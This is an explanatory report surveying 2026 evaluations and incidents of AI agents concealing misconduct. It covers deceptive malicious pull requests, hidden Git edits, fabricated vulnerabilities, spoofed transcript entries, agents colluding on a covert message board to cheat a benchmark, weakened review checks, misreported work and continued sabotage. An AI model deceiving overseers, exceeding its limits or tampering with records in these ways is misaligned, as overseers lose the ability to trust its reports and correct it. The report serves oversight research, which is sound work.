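Astra's pull requests were often misleading, and some hid the malicious part of a change behind an innocent explanation. In some runs Astra submitted harmless contributions first, or came back under a new identity. It also used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, much as Lena Brandt had. It would therefore not be enough for a maintainer to look out for one model's habits.

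Astra sometimes acknowledged the deception in its reasoning. In one excerpt, it considered a comment that truthfully reported passing tests but left out a security probe it had added. It called the omission both "deception intentional" and "authorized stealth". Astra recognised the deception and decided that it had permission, so confusion about the comment's contents can't explain the omission.

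Astra was often more open with the operator it was supposedly working for than with the simulated maintainer, who got a misleading pull request. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most misconduct in early testing, Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An operator reading the log would have seen Astra's requests, but no human was there to answer them. Astra always received the same automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after reasoning that the message was probably automatic.

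When the researchers added one sentence to the same ten scenarios saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. As with the order not to attack in the Mythos 5 replays, an explicit limit prevented most of the attacks but could not be relied on to prevent them all.

The main objection to these results is that Astra often noticed that its environment was fake, and it might have been more careful with real people. When AISI retested it for the October investigation, its reasoning in 89% of runs included the correct statement that the replies to its commands were fabricated. Souly and colleagues accept that this awareness may explain some of the behaviour, but they found that Astra often described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another. In some runs it attacked a target that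 it had earlier described as likely to be real.

Some of the flaws the agent claimed to find in what it called a simulation didn't exist. It once said a 64-character code was 63 characters long and therefore fake. Its instructions had also limited it to certain targets, so attacking others violated those instructions whether or not real people were involved.

OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion from its own tests, which found Astra less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be correct, because OpenAI was summarising a range of tests, while AISI had designed its scenarios to bring out one kind of misconduct. OpenAI later added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider that absence alongside evidence that the model notices when it is being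 tested.

### Did newer models improve, or did they notice the test?

For the October investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through the same kind of simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
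|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

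The 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is a single run. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly judged the attack to be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly judged it to be impractical and might well do worse in an easier scenario. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its figure is probably too low.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the large fall from Mythos 5 to its newer models. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they detected that they were being tested.

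An agent that suspects it is in an alignment test has a reason to hold back, whether or not its targets are fictional. This differs from thinking that the world is simulated, which may make an agent feel free to attack targets it believes are fictional.

Mythos 5 rarely suspected an alignment test, mentioning the possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models mentioned it far more often, and AISI found that models which suspected such a test generally didn't attack. After reading transcripts by hand, the researchers thought such suspicion might partly explain why Opus 5.5 did so well in the replays of the July run.

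A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so silence in its reasoning is not good evidence that it suspected nothing. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise had been for, the model identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers, although it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs. Some of that gap may exist because the question prompted the model to guess. Even so, if a newer model behaves well in runs where it never mentions a test, that doesn't settle whether training made the difference.

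Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never attacked in the new scenarios, but in the replays of the July run both frequently continued the attack on the myNetwork maintainer. The replays also counted preparation as continuing. In them, the agent inherited an attack that was already under way, with a GitHub account and a list of next steps, whereas in the new scenarios it had to think of the attack itself. XenoSpectrum's account of the two investigations similarly says that recognising harm early made an attack less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. A newer model may therefore be much less likely to start an attack without being much more likely to abandon one that is already under way.

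In another, less dramatic comparison, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that an Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. These figures probably come from the assessment that Anthropic published on 9 September, which covered the four other incidents and explicitly excluded AISI's. The dates don't fit a replay of the myNetwork attack, though readers could easily mistake the runs for one. The article says Anthropic responded to the AISI incident the previous month, and that response came in August, so the figures were public before the October investigations.

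Mythos 5.1 did better in both comparisons, but how often it still misbehaved differed greatly between them. AISI caught it attempting the full attack once in 300 runs, while in Anthropic's simulations it did something severely harmful nearly a third of the time. The scenarios and definitions of harm differed, so neither figure is a general rate for the model. Someone who saw only AISI's figure might reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had fixed the problem.

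## Have AI agents altered the records that reviewers rely on?

The myNetwork agent rewrote the Git history of its pull request, but AISI still had the agent's transcript. An investigation like AISI's depends on at least one record the agent has not altered.

In three other cases reported in 2026, agents altered or removed records of their own work. An early version of an Anthropic model kept unauthorised edits out of a Git history, an OpenAI model erased evidence of how it had done a task, and dozens of OpenAI agents put false entries in their transcripts. Investigators found no sign that any of these agents had erased anything already in its transcript.

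### Edits missing from the Git history

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026. The model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, describes a few instances in which earlier versions, used inside the company, did something they seemed to know was forbidden and then tried to conceal it. In one, the model lacked permission to edit certain files, found a way to edit them anyway, and then took further steps so that the changes "would not appear in the change history on git".

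According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), people at the company review code before it enters the shared codebases, and a Claude model also checks whether each proposed change does what its author says. Both reviews start from the changes that Git lists. An edit missing from that list can stay in place without approval, and a developer who later finds it cannot use the Git history to learn who made it.

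The edit was still in the session transcript, which Anthropic's researchers later examined. The company had tested an early version of the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, but the test missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only in everyday use. An automated monitor that checked much of that use afterwards caught several of the most serious incidents, possibly including this one.

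Anthropic reported such attempts in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. It also reported that its monitoring had found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. In the risk update, it reported dishonesty about rule-breaking, or attempts to make it harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 completions (single responses from the model). The figures are compatible because Anthropic was counting different things in different units. They cover only what it detected, so the true rates could be higher.

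Most of those sessions probably gave the model nothing to hide. An auditor would learn more from how often the model covered its tracks after breaking a rule. Anthropic reported attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, but dividing one figure by the other does not give the share that the model hid, because both are upper limits. The company described the rule-breaking as usually overt. It also warned that cover-ups might be more common in settings where the model can more easily see that one is possible.

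### An innocent comment and the activity behind it

The system card analyzes what appears to be the same episode more closely. The model cleaned up after its workaround and added a code comment saying this would keep later file comparisons tidy. Anthropic accepted that this reason was technically plausible. Developers do remove temporary changes so that the next diff shows only the changes that matter, and a reviewer who read the comment would have had little reason to doubt it.

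Anthropic's researchers could also examine the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. One tool finds recurring patterns in these numbers, called features, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them most. Features associated with backdoors and malware were active while the model was planning its workaround, which it called "sneaky". A feature associated with strategic manipulation was active during the clean-up. The researchers also used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe internal activity in words, which described the clean-up as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

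Anthropic concluded that these early versions were aware of their deception even where their written reasoning left this unclear. The features alone don't establish this awareness. In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then tried to get the same result another way. Features associated with secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic interpreted these features as tracking the act of getting around a check, not as evidence that the model thought this was wrong.

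The verbaliser's evidence in the Git case is more specific because it concerns the purpose of the clean-up. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent details, and treats a concept as well supported only when it recurs. Several of the descriptions met that standard by mentioning avoiding detection or making settings look innocent. Together with the model's own use of the word "sneaky", they make it hard to believe that the model was only tidying files, though no reviewer outside Anthropic could have done the same analysis.

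The tools also helped distinguish an accident from a cover-up. In one session, the instructions told the model not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that this was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating became active.

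The model then submitted the leaked number without disclosing where it came from. It also widened the margin of error so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone checking only the submission would have seen a good estimate with a sensible margin. The transcript showed the deception in plain words, so in this case a person reading it could have caught the deception without special tools.

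Earlier versions of Mythos Preview also occasionally fabricated evidence by adding a security weakness to a program they had been asked to check and reporting it as an existing flaw. Anthropic saw this only in sandboxes, never in software that anyone was using. A reviewer who opened the file would have found the weakness where the model had reported it, and would have needed the original version to discover that the model had added it.

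In another instance, the model was told to take only read-only actions but wrote a command that would have posted a real comment on GitHub, and labelled the command a dry run. Someone skimming the log might have trusted the label without checking the command. When a safeguard denied the command, the model claimed it had been an accident.

### Anthropic's reading of the motive

Anthropic is fairly confident that the earlier versions broke rules to finish the tasks users had given them, and it found no evidence of a hidden goal. The aim of finishing the task explains the unauthorised edit well, since the model needed to change those files. It explains the hiding less directly, because the files had changed whether or not Git recorded it. The model may have expected someone to undo the edit or reject the work. In that case, it hid the edit from people who might have objected so that it could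 complete the task.

In response, Anthropic added training exercises that penalised unwanted workarounds. In some of them, the misbehaviour had already happened and the model had to admit it. According to Anthropic, the exercises gave no reward for completing the task, because such a reward might have encouraged the model to do the same things less visibly.

Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version of the model. The model may have stopped covering up its actions or become better at avoiding detection, but Anthropic has some evidence against the second possibility. When Anthropic told the model to carry out a secret side task alongside its main one, the model succeeded without a monitor noticing in only about 4% of runs with long written reasoning. However, the model may have recognised these exercises as tests, and they did not closely match its work inside the company.

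The improvement did not last into later models, at least in AISI's tests. Three months later, Mythos 5 rewrote the history of its pull request in those tests. In April, Anthropic had rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview acting on its own against people's wishes as very low, though higher than for previous models. By the time it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm of this kind as low rather than very low, citing uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

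### METR's study inside four companies

In February and March 2026, while Anthropic was testing Mythos Preview, METR studied agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information, such as how staff used them. The study examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating.

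In *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, Vermes describes a case from the study in which an internal OpenAI model was told to use particular software for a task. The model reached its answer without that software and added code to erase the evidence of how it had done so.

The answer may well have been correct, but people often have a reason for naming a tool, such as letting colleagues repeat the calculation. Someone who checked only the answer would have had no reason to ask how the model got it, and would have found part of the evidence missing if they had asked.

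METR found no incident in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. Its catalogue for the study, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The OpenAI case is probably among the 44. If so, the model removed traces from its work but left enough in the logs for someone to catch it. METR concluded that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44.

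The catalogue cannot show how often agents behave like this. Eighteen incidents came from METR's own evaluations, where METR found more than 100 cheating solutions and picked the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, 13 of them about Mythos Preview, so the catalogue partly repeats Anthropic's reporting and does not independently confirm it. It also does not show that Anthropic's models hide more than other companies' models, because a company that publishes more incidents will have more entries in it.

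METR also could not rule out much worse incidents that companies had missed or chosen not to report. This especially weakens its finding about logs, because METR could not have catalogued an incident if the agent had erased all evidence of it.

METR had other reasons to think such an agent was unlikely. Agents were much weaker at stealth than at engineering, it said, and the most advanced models still had to reason in writing to solve hard problems. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, and METR thinks the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

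METR's finding about motive was similar to Anthropic's. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded the limits set for them to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. It expected larger and more robust rogue deployments to become considerably more plausible within months.

### Why agents at OpenAI worried about their transcripts

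In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced the attack to an attempt to cheat on a test. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

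The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each task requires an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. The instructions made clear that only that weakness counted. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release as a product, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

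OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some, most of them stuck on impossible tasks, discovered that they could exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently with the main aim of learning how ExploitGym's scoring worked. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but believed it would help the group.

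Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without hacking the program. They thought they would be caught if they submitted it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by the forbidden route, because they expected the scorer to find that moment in the log. They therefore wanted a way to make a transcript show a proper solution, and the poisoned agents also wanted to remove the evidence already in theirs.

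The agents put a lot of work into this. One became a kind of manager, sending out about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. More than 15% of the assignments it sent were directly about manipulating transcripts. Other agents agreed to experiments that risked failing their own tasks so the group could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have managed alone.

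### False entries and failed deletions

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from agents that had used the message board. At least 20% of these agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. At least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contained spoofed tool calls, where the transcript shows a different command or result from the real one. In one transcript, the agent seems to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The agent then noted in its reasoning that the spoof had worked.

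All the successful spoofs that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They also looked for subtler spoofs, and for agents that had spoofed many commands to achieve something, but found none. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 7% of the agents had falsified their results.

The tests were easy to spot partly because the agents had no reason to disguise them. A false result that looked ordinary might not stand out the way "SPOOFTEST" does, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.

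Even a more careful spoof would have left some evidence, because an agent had to set it up with actions that appeared in its transcript. An auditor who found those actions would know where to start distrusting the entries, but might not be able to recover what the agent did after that. The auditor would have to check every transcript for this setup, even those of agents that seemed incapable of inventing the method, because the agents that developed it had shared it on the board, where others could copy it.

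Agents had less success erasing existing records. Some found that they could edit or delete logs in their own working environment, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative record. Some poisoned agents deleted files anyway in case it helped. Others tried approaches that were more likely to work, but Wijk and colleagues saw none succeed by 13 July, the last day their investigation covered. They also saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages on the board.

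They could not rule out an undetected deletion. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and at least some of these gaps occurred because the agents' working environments were reset. A gap is therefore poor evidence of tampering, but an auditor who is used to gaps and assumes they are all harmless can miss real tampering.

### Does it matter that the agents meant to fool a scorer?

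Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain why it wanted to manipulate its transcript, the reason was to trick the automated scorer, never to deceive people. The agents' behaviour fits this, because they showed no interest in disguising their chain of thought, which would have exposed them to any person who read it. But at least one agent wondered whether its thoughts were being logged, so some of this openness may have come from a mistaken belief that nobody could see the reasoning. If so, the openness might disappear once agents learn that their reasoning is visible.

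The agents were attempting concealment, because they believed the scorer would check their work, but their stated aim is a good reason not to describe the incident as a plot against human auditors. If agents had faked solutions to impossible tasks, they would also have misled OpenAI's staff, who were running the benchmark to find out what the company's models could do.

Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents feared, and that the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags they had worked out. If so, the false entries could not have affected the scoring, but they could still have misled OpenAI's staff, the outside investigators and the AI systems that helped them, all of whom were reading the same transcripts.

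A false entry is just as misleading whatever the agent's reason for making it. Suppose the agent that fixed the recipe program falsely claims that its tests passed, and spoofs the transcript entry for the test command. An auditor who checked the transcript would find what looked like proof, and would probably trust the claim more than if they had never checked.

An agent's reason for tampering affects how easily someone can detect it. An agent that wants to satisfy a scorer needs to falsify only what it expects the scorer to check. It can leave its preparations, its reasoning and its messages about cheating visible, as the OpenAI agents did. To deceive a human investigator, it would have to make all of these fit the same false account, which is much harder. But such an agent would presumably also take more care over each entry, so the fact that the July tests were easy to spot is only weak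 evidence that its work would be too.

An agent could plausibly falsify its transcript to deceive a person. The OpenAI agents could falsify entries in a transcript, the record investigators turn to when they no longer trust the others. About two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the myNetwork agent altered records specifically to mislead people, although these were its own posts and the history of its own branch, which contributors can ordinarily edit. Neither incident involved an agent falsifying its transcript to deceive a person.

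Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judged in October that AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. He noted that the recent incidents had left much evidence in logs and written reasoning, but he could not take into account incidents that nobody had noticed. The Hugging Face transcripts are better evidence than most because OpenAI selected most of them by whether an agent had used the message board, not because anyone already suspected it of tampering. Investigators found many crude tests but no sophisticated cover-up among those roughly 1,300 transcripts.

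Rein still recommends treating transcripts as untrusted input, and protecting the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face case supports his advice, even though the tests were crude, because the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators as evidence contained the false entries.

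## How common is concealment in coding work?

Most of the incidents above were discovered because something had visibly gone wrong, so they can't show how often agents hide things in ordinary work. The closest measurement comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the research organisation Transluce of 8,600 real coding sessions. Transluce found severe cases of two kinds of misconduct, each in about 2% of the public sessions it examined, and almost none in its own sessions. Only some of these cases were concealment.

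### Where the sessions came from

More than half of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of real work with coding agents, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of agents. The SWE-chat sessions come from developers of public GitHub projects who agreed to have them logged (*SWE-chat*, 2026). These developers are early adopters and may not be typical of coding agent users. The collection also can't show how agents behave in a company's private code.

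Real sessions have a large advantage over laboratory tests because there is no test for the agents to notice and adjust their behavior to. The drawback is that nobody controls which model gets which work. About 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged for false claims of success ran on one Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. The newest model in Transluce's charts, Opus 4.7, had fewer than 50 sessions, so the results may not hold for the models that developers use now.

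### How Transluce judged them

The two kinds of misconduct were overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling meant giving the user a misleadingly good account of the work, and Transluce counted it only if the agent could easily have given an accurate one. Monitor evasion meant weakening a check on the work without permission. "Just get it done" did not count as permission, but a "yes" did if the agent had just explained which check it wanted to skip.

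A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Flagrant cases included inventing test results and breaking a rule the agent had just acknowledged. Serious consequences included unreviewed code reaching a live product and deletions that were hard to reverse.

Anthropic's Opus 5 judged every transcript against written rules. Another Claude model had drafted the rules from the researchers' descriptions and examples, and the researchers rewrote them where needed. They tried the rules on 100 random sessions, read some of the cases marked severe, and compared the verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rules again.

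These steps should have removed many false alarms from the severe cases. They did much less to find cases that Opus 5 had missed, and an AI judge can be too lenient with an agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used a different AI judge to check agents' claims against the logs of SWE-chat sessions. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the logs did not support. They drew no conclusions from that measure. Transluce's judge may well be better, but Transluce did not design its checks to measure how much the judge missed.

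### What the 2% consists of

The table shows the share of sessions in which the judge found each kind of misconduct.

| Misconduct | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe cases | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe cases | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The figure of about 2% therefore applies only to SWE-chat. Across all sessions, each severe rate is about 1%. The two groups probably differed in their tasks, models and review rules, and any of these could explain the gap.

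One SWE-chat user had 41 of the severe monitor evasion cases, almost half of the total. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions contained unusually explicit rules about code review, which gave the agents more rules to break. Without those 41 cases, the severe rate would be about 1.1%. In many other sessions, nobody had asked for a review, so the agent had no check to evade. Those sessions lower the overall rate, so the rate among sessions with a check must be higher than 1.9%, but Transluce did not report it.

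The difficulty of the work probably matters too. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt that inspired Transluce's categories, describes similar behaviour in agents he has used. He warns that he often gives them tasks that are very hard or whose results are hard to check, and lets them run alone for a long time, which likely makes the behaviour more common and more visible.

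### Which cases were concealment

In one severe case, an agent opened a pull request on a project that required an approving review before any merge. It told the user that the automatic checks had passed and that it was merging. It then removed the review requirement, merged its own change and put the requirement back. The merge automatically deployed the unreviewed code to a live sandbox.

The agent clearly acted without authorisation, but it is less clear that it was hiding anything. It did not mention removing the requirement, but an omission alone is not concealment. Restoring the requirement made the settings look untouched, but it also protected the project from other unreviewed changes, so it would have made sense even if nobody was checking.

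False approvals are stronger examples. Some agents claimed that a review had passed before it was complete, and others invented a human's approval. An agent that reports a pass too early may be overclaiming because it expects the review to succeed. An invented approval is much harder to explain as overclaiming, because its main effect is to hide that nobody approved the change. In another session, an agent that was only supposed to coordinate other agents made the changes itself after one of those agents failed. It then marked the work as a success, which hid both the failure and its own breach of the rules.

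Much of the overselling was more ordinary. One agent added a link to a website's menu and listed it under "Verified working", although the page required a sign-in and the agent had never seen it. The agent had written the code and knew it had been deployed, so it had decent reason to expect the link to be there. But it overstated how much it had checked, and the user could check for the link by looking at the menu.

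Many agents that evaded a check were taking a shortcut. One acknowledged that the user had asked for a particular review process, then decided that the job was a "small, well-defined fix that doesn't need the full workflow machinery". Transluce found that agents often called such shortcuts pragmatic. Taking one is disobedient, but it is concealment only if the agent also hides it.

Transluce did not count concealment separately, but under its rules, hiding evidence on purpose would make a case flagrant and therefore severe. If the judge applied those rules correctly, a rough upper limit for clear concealment is 3.7% of SWE-chat sessions, the sum of the two severe rates. The real share is probably well below that, because some sessions may contain both kinds of misconduct and many severe cases involved no hiding.

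This limit does not cover concealment by omission, which Transluce found hard to detect because the judge had to check the whole transcript for something the agent should have mentioned. Agents also normally leave most of their actions out of their reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports in SWE-chat referred to only about one action in eleven, whether or not the user later had to correct the work. Users don't want a report that lists every file the agent opened, so an auditor can infer very little about intent from a missing action.

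### Would Claude models secretly sabotage research?

AISI instead built situations in which an agent might have a reason to misbehave. It asked the agent to help with AI safety research inside a simulated AI company, then checked whether the agent sabotaged the research by deliberately doing poor work. This kind of sabotage nearly always involves concealment, because an agent that openly declined to do good work would be refusing the task.

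In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5. AISI first shared results from this work in November 2025. In a typical task, the agent was asked to help make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some scenarios that model was the agent itself. Another AI model played the user and made up the results of the agent's commands.

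In this unprompted test, nobody told the agent to sabotage anything, and nothing in its earlier work suggested it. An AI judge flagged a small share of runs. People reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the agent had given a reasonable justification for a choice that was not the best one. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, but they did so openly, so a user would have known the work was not done.

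In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* extended the tests to 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models. It again found no unprompted sabotage, and the two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused.

Finding no sabotage does not rule out rare sabotage. If each of the 297 scenarios counted as one independent trial, a model that sabotaged 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never doing so in the test. More runs would narrow the range of plausible rates, but only for situations like the ones AISI built. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary of the first round, also warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage only when it was confident of success.

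The April round added a continuation test, which checked whether a model would correct or continue sabotage that had already begun. Another model wrote realistic records of an agent starting to sabotage a task. AISI then cut the records off at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own history. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

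AISI also compared the models' reasoning with what they showed the user, in cases where the inherited history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on. Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why. This is the clearest evidence of concealment in the two rounds, but it only covers what Mythos Preview did after inheriting sabotage. Ordinary users will seldom ask a model to continue sabotage, though this could happen when one agent takes over another's unfinished work.

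All four models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in a real company. In the first round, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 26.5% of cases without separate reasoning and 36.3% with it.

### Why there is no single rate

Transluce's 2% and AISI's 0% and 7% measure different things, so it would be a mistake to average them. Transluce's figure is a share of ordinary sessions, mostly with Opus 4.6, and covers misleading reports and weakened checks. AISI's figures are shares of runs in situations it designed, and cover sabotage by other models. The two also used different judges to decide what counted. Anthropic's figure for clear cover-ups by Mythos Preview uses another definition.

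The situation an agent faces can also greatly change the result. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took 100 real SWE-chat sessions, cut each one partway through, and had an AI model continue it in the user's place. The study steered the sessions into three situations and tested three models from different companies, for 900 runs in all. An AI judge found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals.

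In one situation, the agent's own login failed, but a colleague's working credentials were in a nearby file. The agent used them in 1 to 6 of 100 runs, depending on the model. Across all three situations, the rate of the tested behaviour ranged from 1% to 94% and depended more on the situation than on the model. Lim and Neo were measuring overeagerness, which means going beyond what the user would expect in order to finish the job. But an agent that submits work under a colleague's identity misleads a reviewer about who did it, even if it does so only to finish the job.

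To estimate a general rate, researchers would therefore need to know how often agents meet each kind of situation in real work. AI companies have the best data on this because they monitor their own staff's use of agents, but Lim and Neo point out that outside researchers cannot use it.

### Estimating what nobody found

Even with a single definition and a representative set of sessions, a count of detected cases would not give the true rate of concealment. The share of sessions that a judge flags is

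m = p × d + (1 − p) × f

where p is the true share of sessions with concealment, d is the share of those that the judge catches, and f is the share of honest sessions that it flags by mistake.

When concealment is rare, false alarms can greatly inflate the measured rate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions contain concealment, and the judge catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest sessions. It will flag 1,079 sessions, only about 7% of them genuine cases, and the measured rate will be more than ten times the true one. People can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged session, but they will still miss the 20 cases the judge did not flag.

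Those missing cases can change the estimate a lot. If a checked count finds concealment in 1% of sessions, the true rate is 1.1% if the judge catches nine cases in ten, and 5% if it catches one in five. The count alone can't show which rate is right. The missed cases are also likely to be the best hidden, so a new model that hid its actions more skilfully could appear to hide them less often.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger collection of 20,574 sessions, including thousands from SWE-chat. They counted a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. Of the 16,118 problems they found, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work, for example by claiming a feature worked when the developer could see it did not. A developer who believed a false report would not have objected, so the count leaves out every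 successful deception.

Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of problems between February 2025 and April 2026. But the overall rate of problems was falling, so agents did not necessarily misreport their work more often.

Comparing two monitors can help estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose the first finds 40 genuine cases and the second finds 30, including 24 of the first monitor's 40. The second therefore caught 60% of the cases the first found. If it also caught 60% of all cases, there are 50 in total. Together the monitors found 46, which leaves about four undiscovered. This works only if the monitors make unrelated mistakes. A lie good enough to fool one AI model will often fool another, and the estimate will then be too low.

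Another way is to run a monitor on transcripts whose contents are already known. METR released *MALT* (2025), a set of 10,919 labelled agent transcripts, partly because researchers had few public examples for testing their monitors' accuracy. Running a monitor on such a set shows how often it catches the kinds of misconduct the set contains, which may be easier to spot than misconduct that nobody has found yet.

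### From one session to a large company

A company that runs many agent sessions can have frequent incidents even if the rate per session is low. Suppose a hypothetical company has 5,000 developers who each start 20 agent sessions every working day. That is 100,000 sessions a day, or 25 million in a year of 250 working days.

If the company's agents severely oversold their work in 1.8% of sessions, as agents in SWE-chat did, it would have 1,800 severe cases a day. At the 0.1% rate that Transluce found in its own sessions, it would have 100. In many of these cases, the agent would have misreported its work without deliberately hiding anything. But even if agents covered something up in only one session in a million, the company could expect about 25 cover-ups a year.

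The calculation also assumes that cases are spread evenly, which is unrealistic, as the SWE-chat user with 41 severe cases shows. A company might have almost no cases for months and then many after one team gives its agents new instructions. A small random sample of sessions could easily miss that team.

If a person needs 15 minutes to check a flagged transcript, which is another assumption, checking 100 cases a day would take 25 hours, the workload of about three full-time staff. At 1,800 cases a day, the company would need 56 people, even if its monitor never raised a false alarm.

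## How well do human reviewers find malicious code?

Reviewers often miss security flaws that researchers have planted in code, but they usually do much better when told to look for them. Most of the experiments used flaws that imitated honest mistakes, so the results are an imperfect guide to how well reviewers catch code like the malware Demir spotted in July, which an agent was trying to get accepted.

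### Experiments with planted flaws

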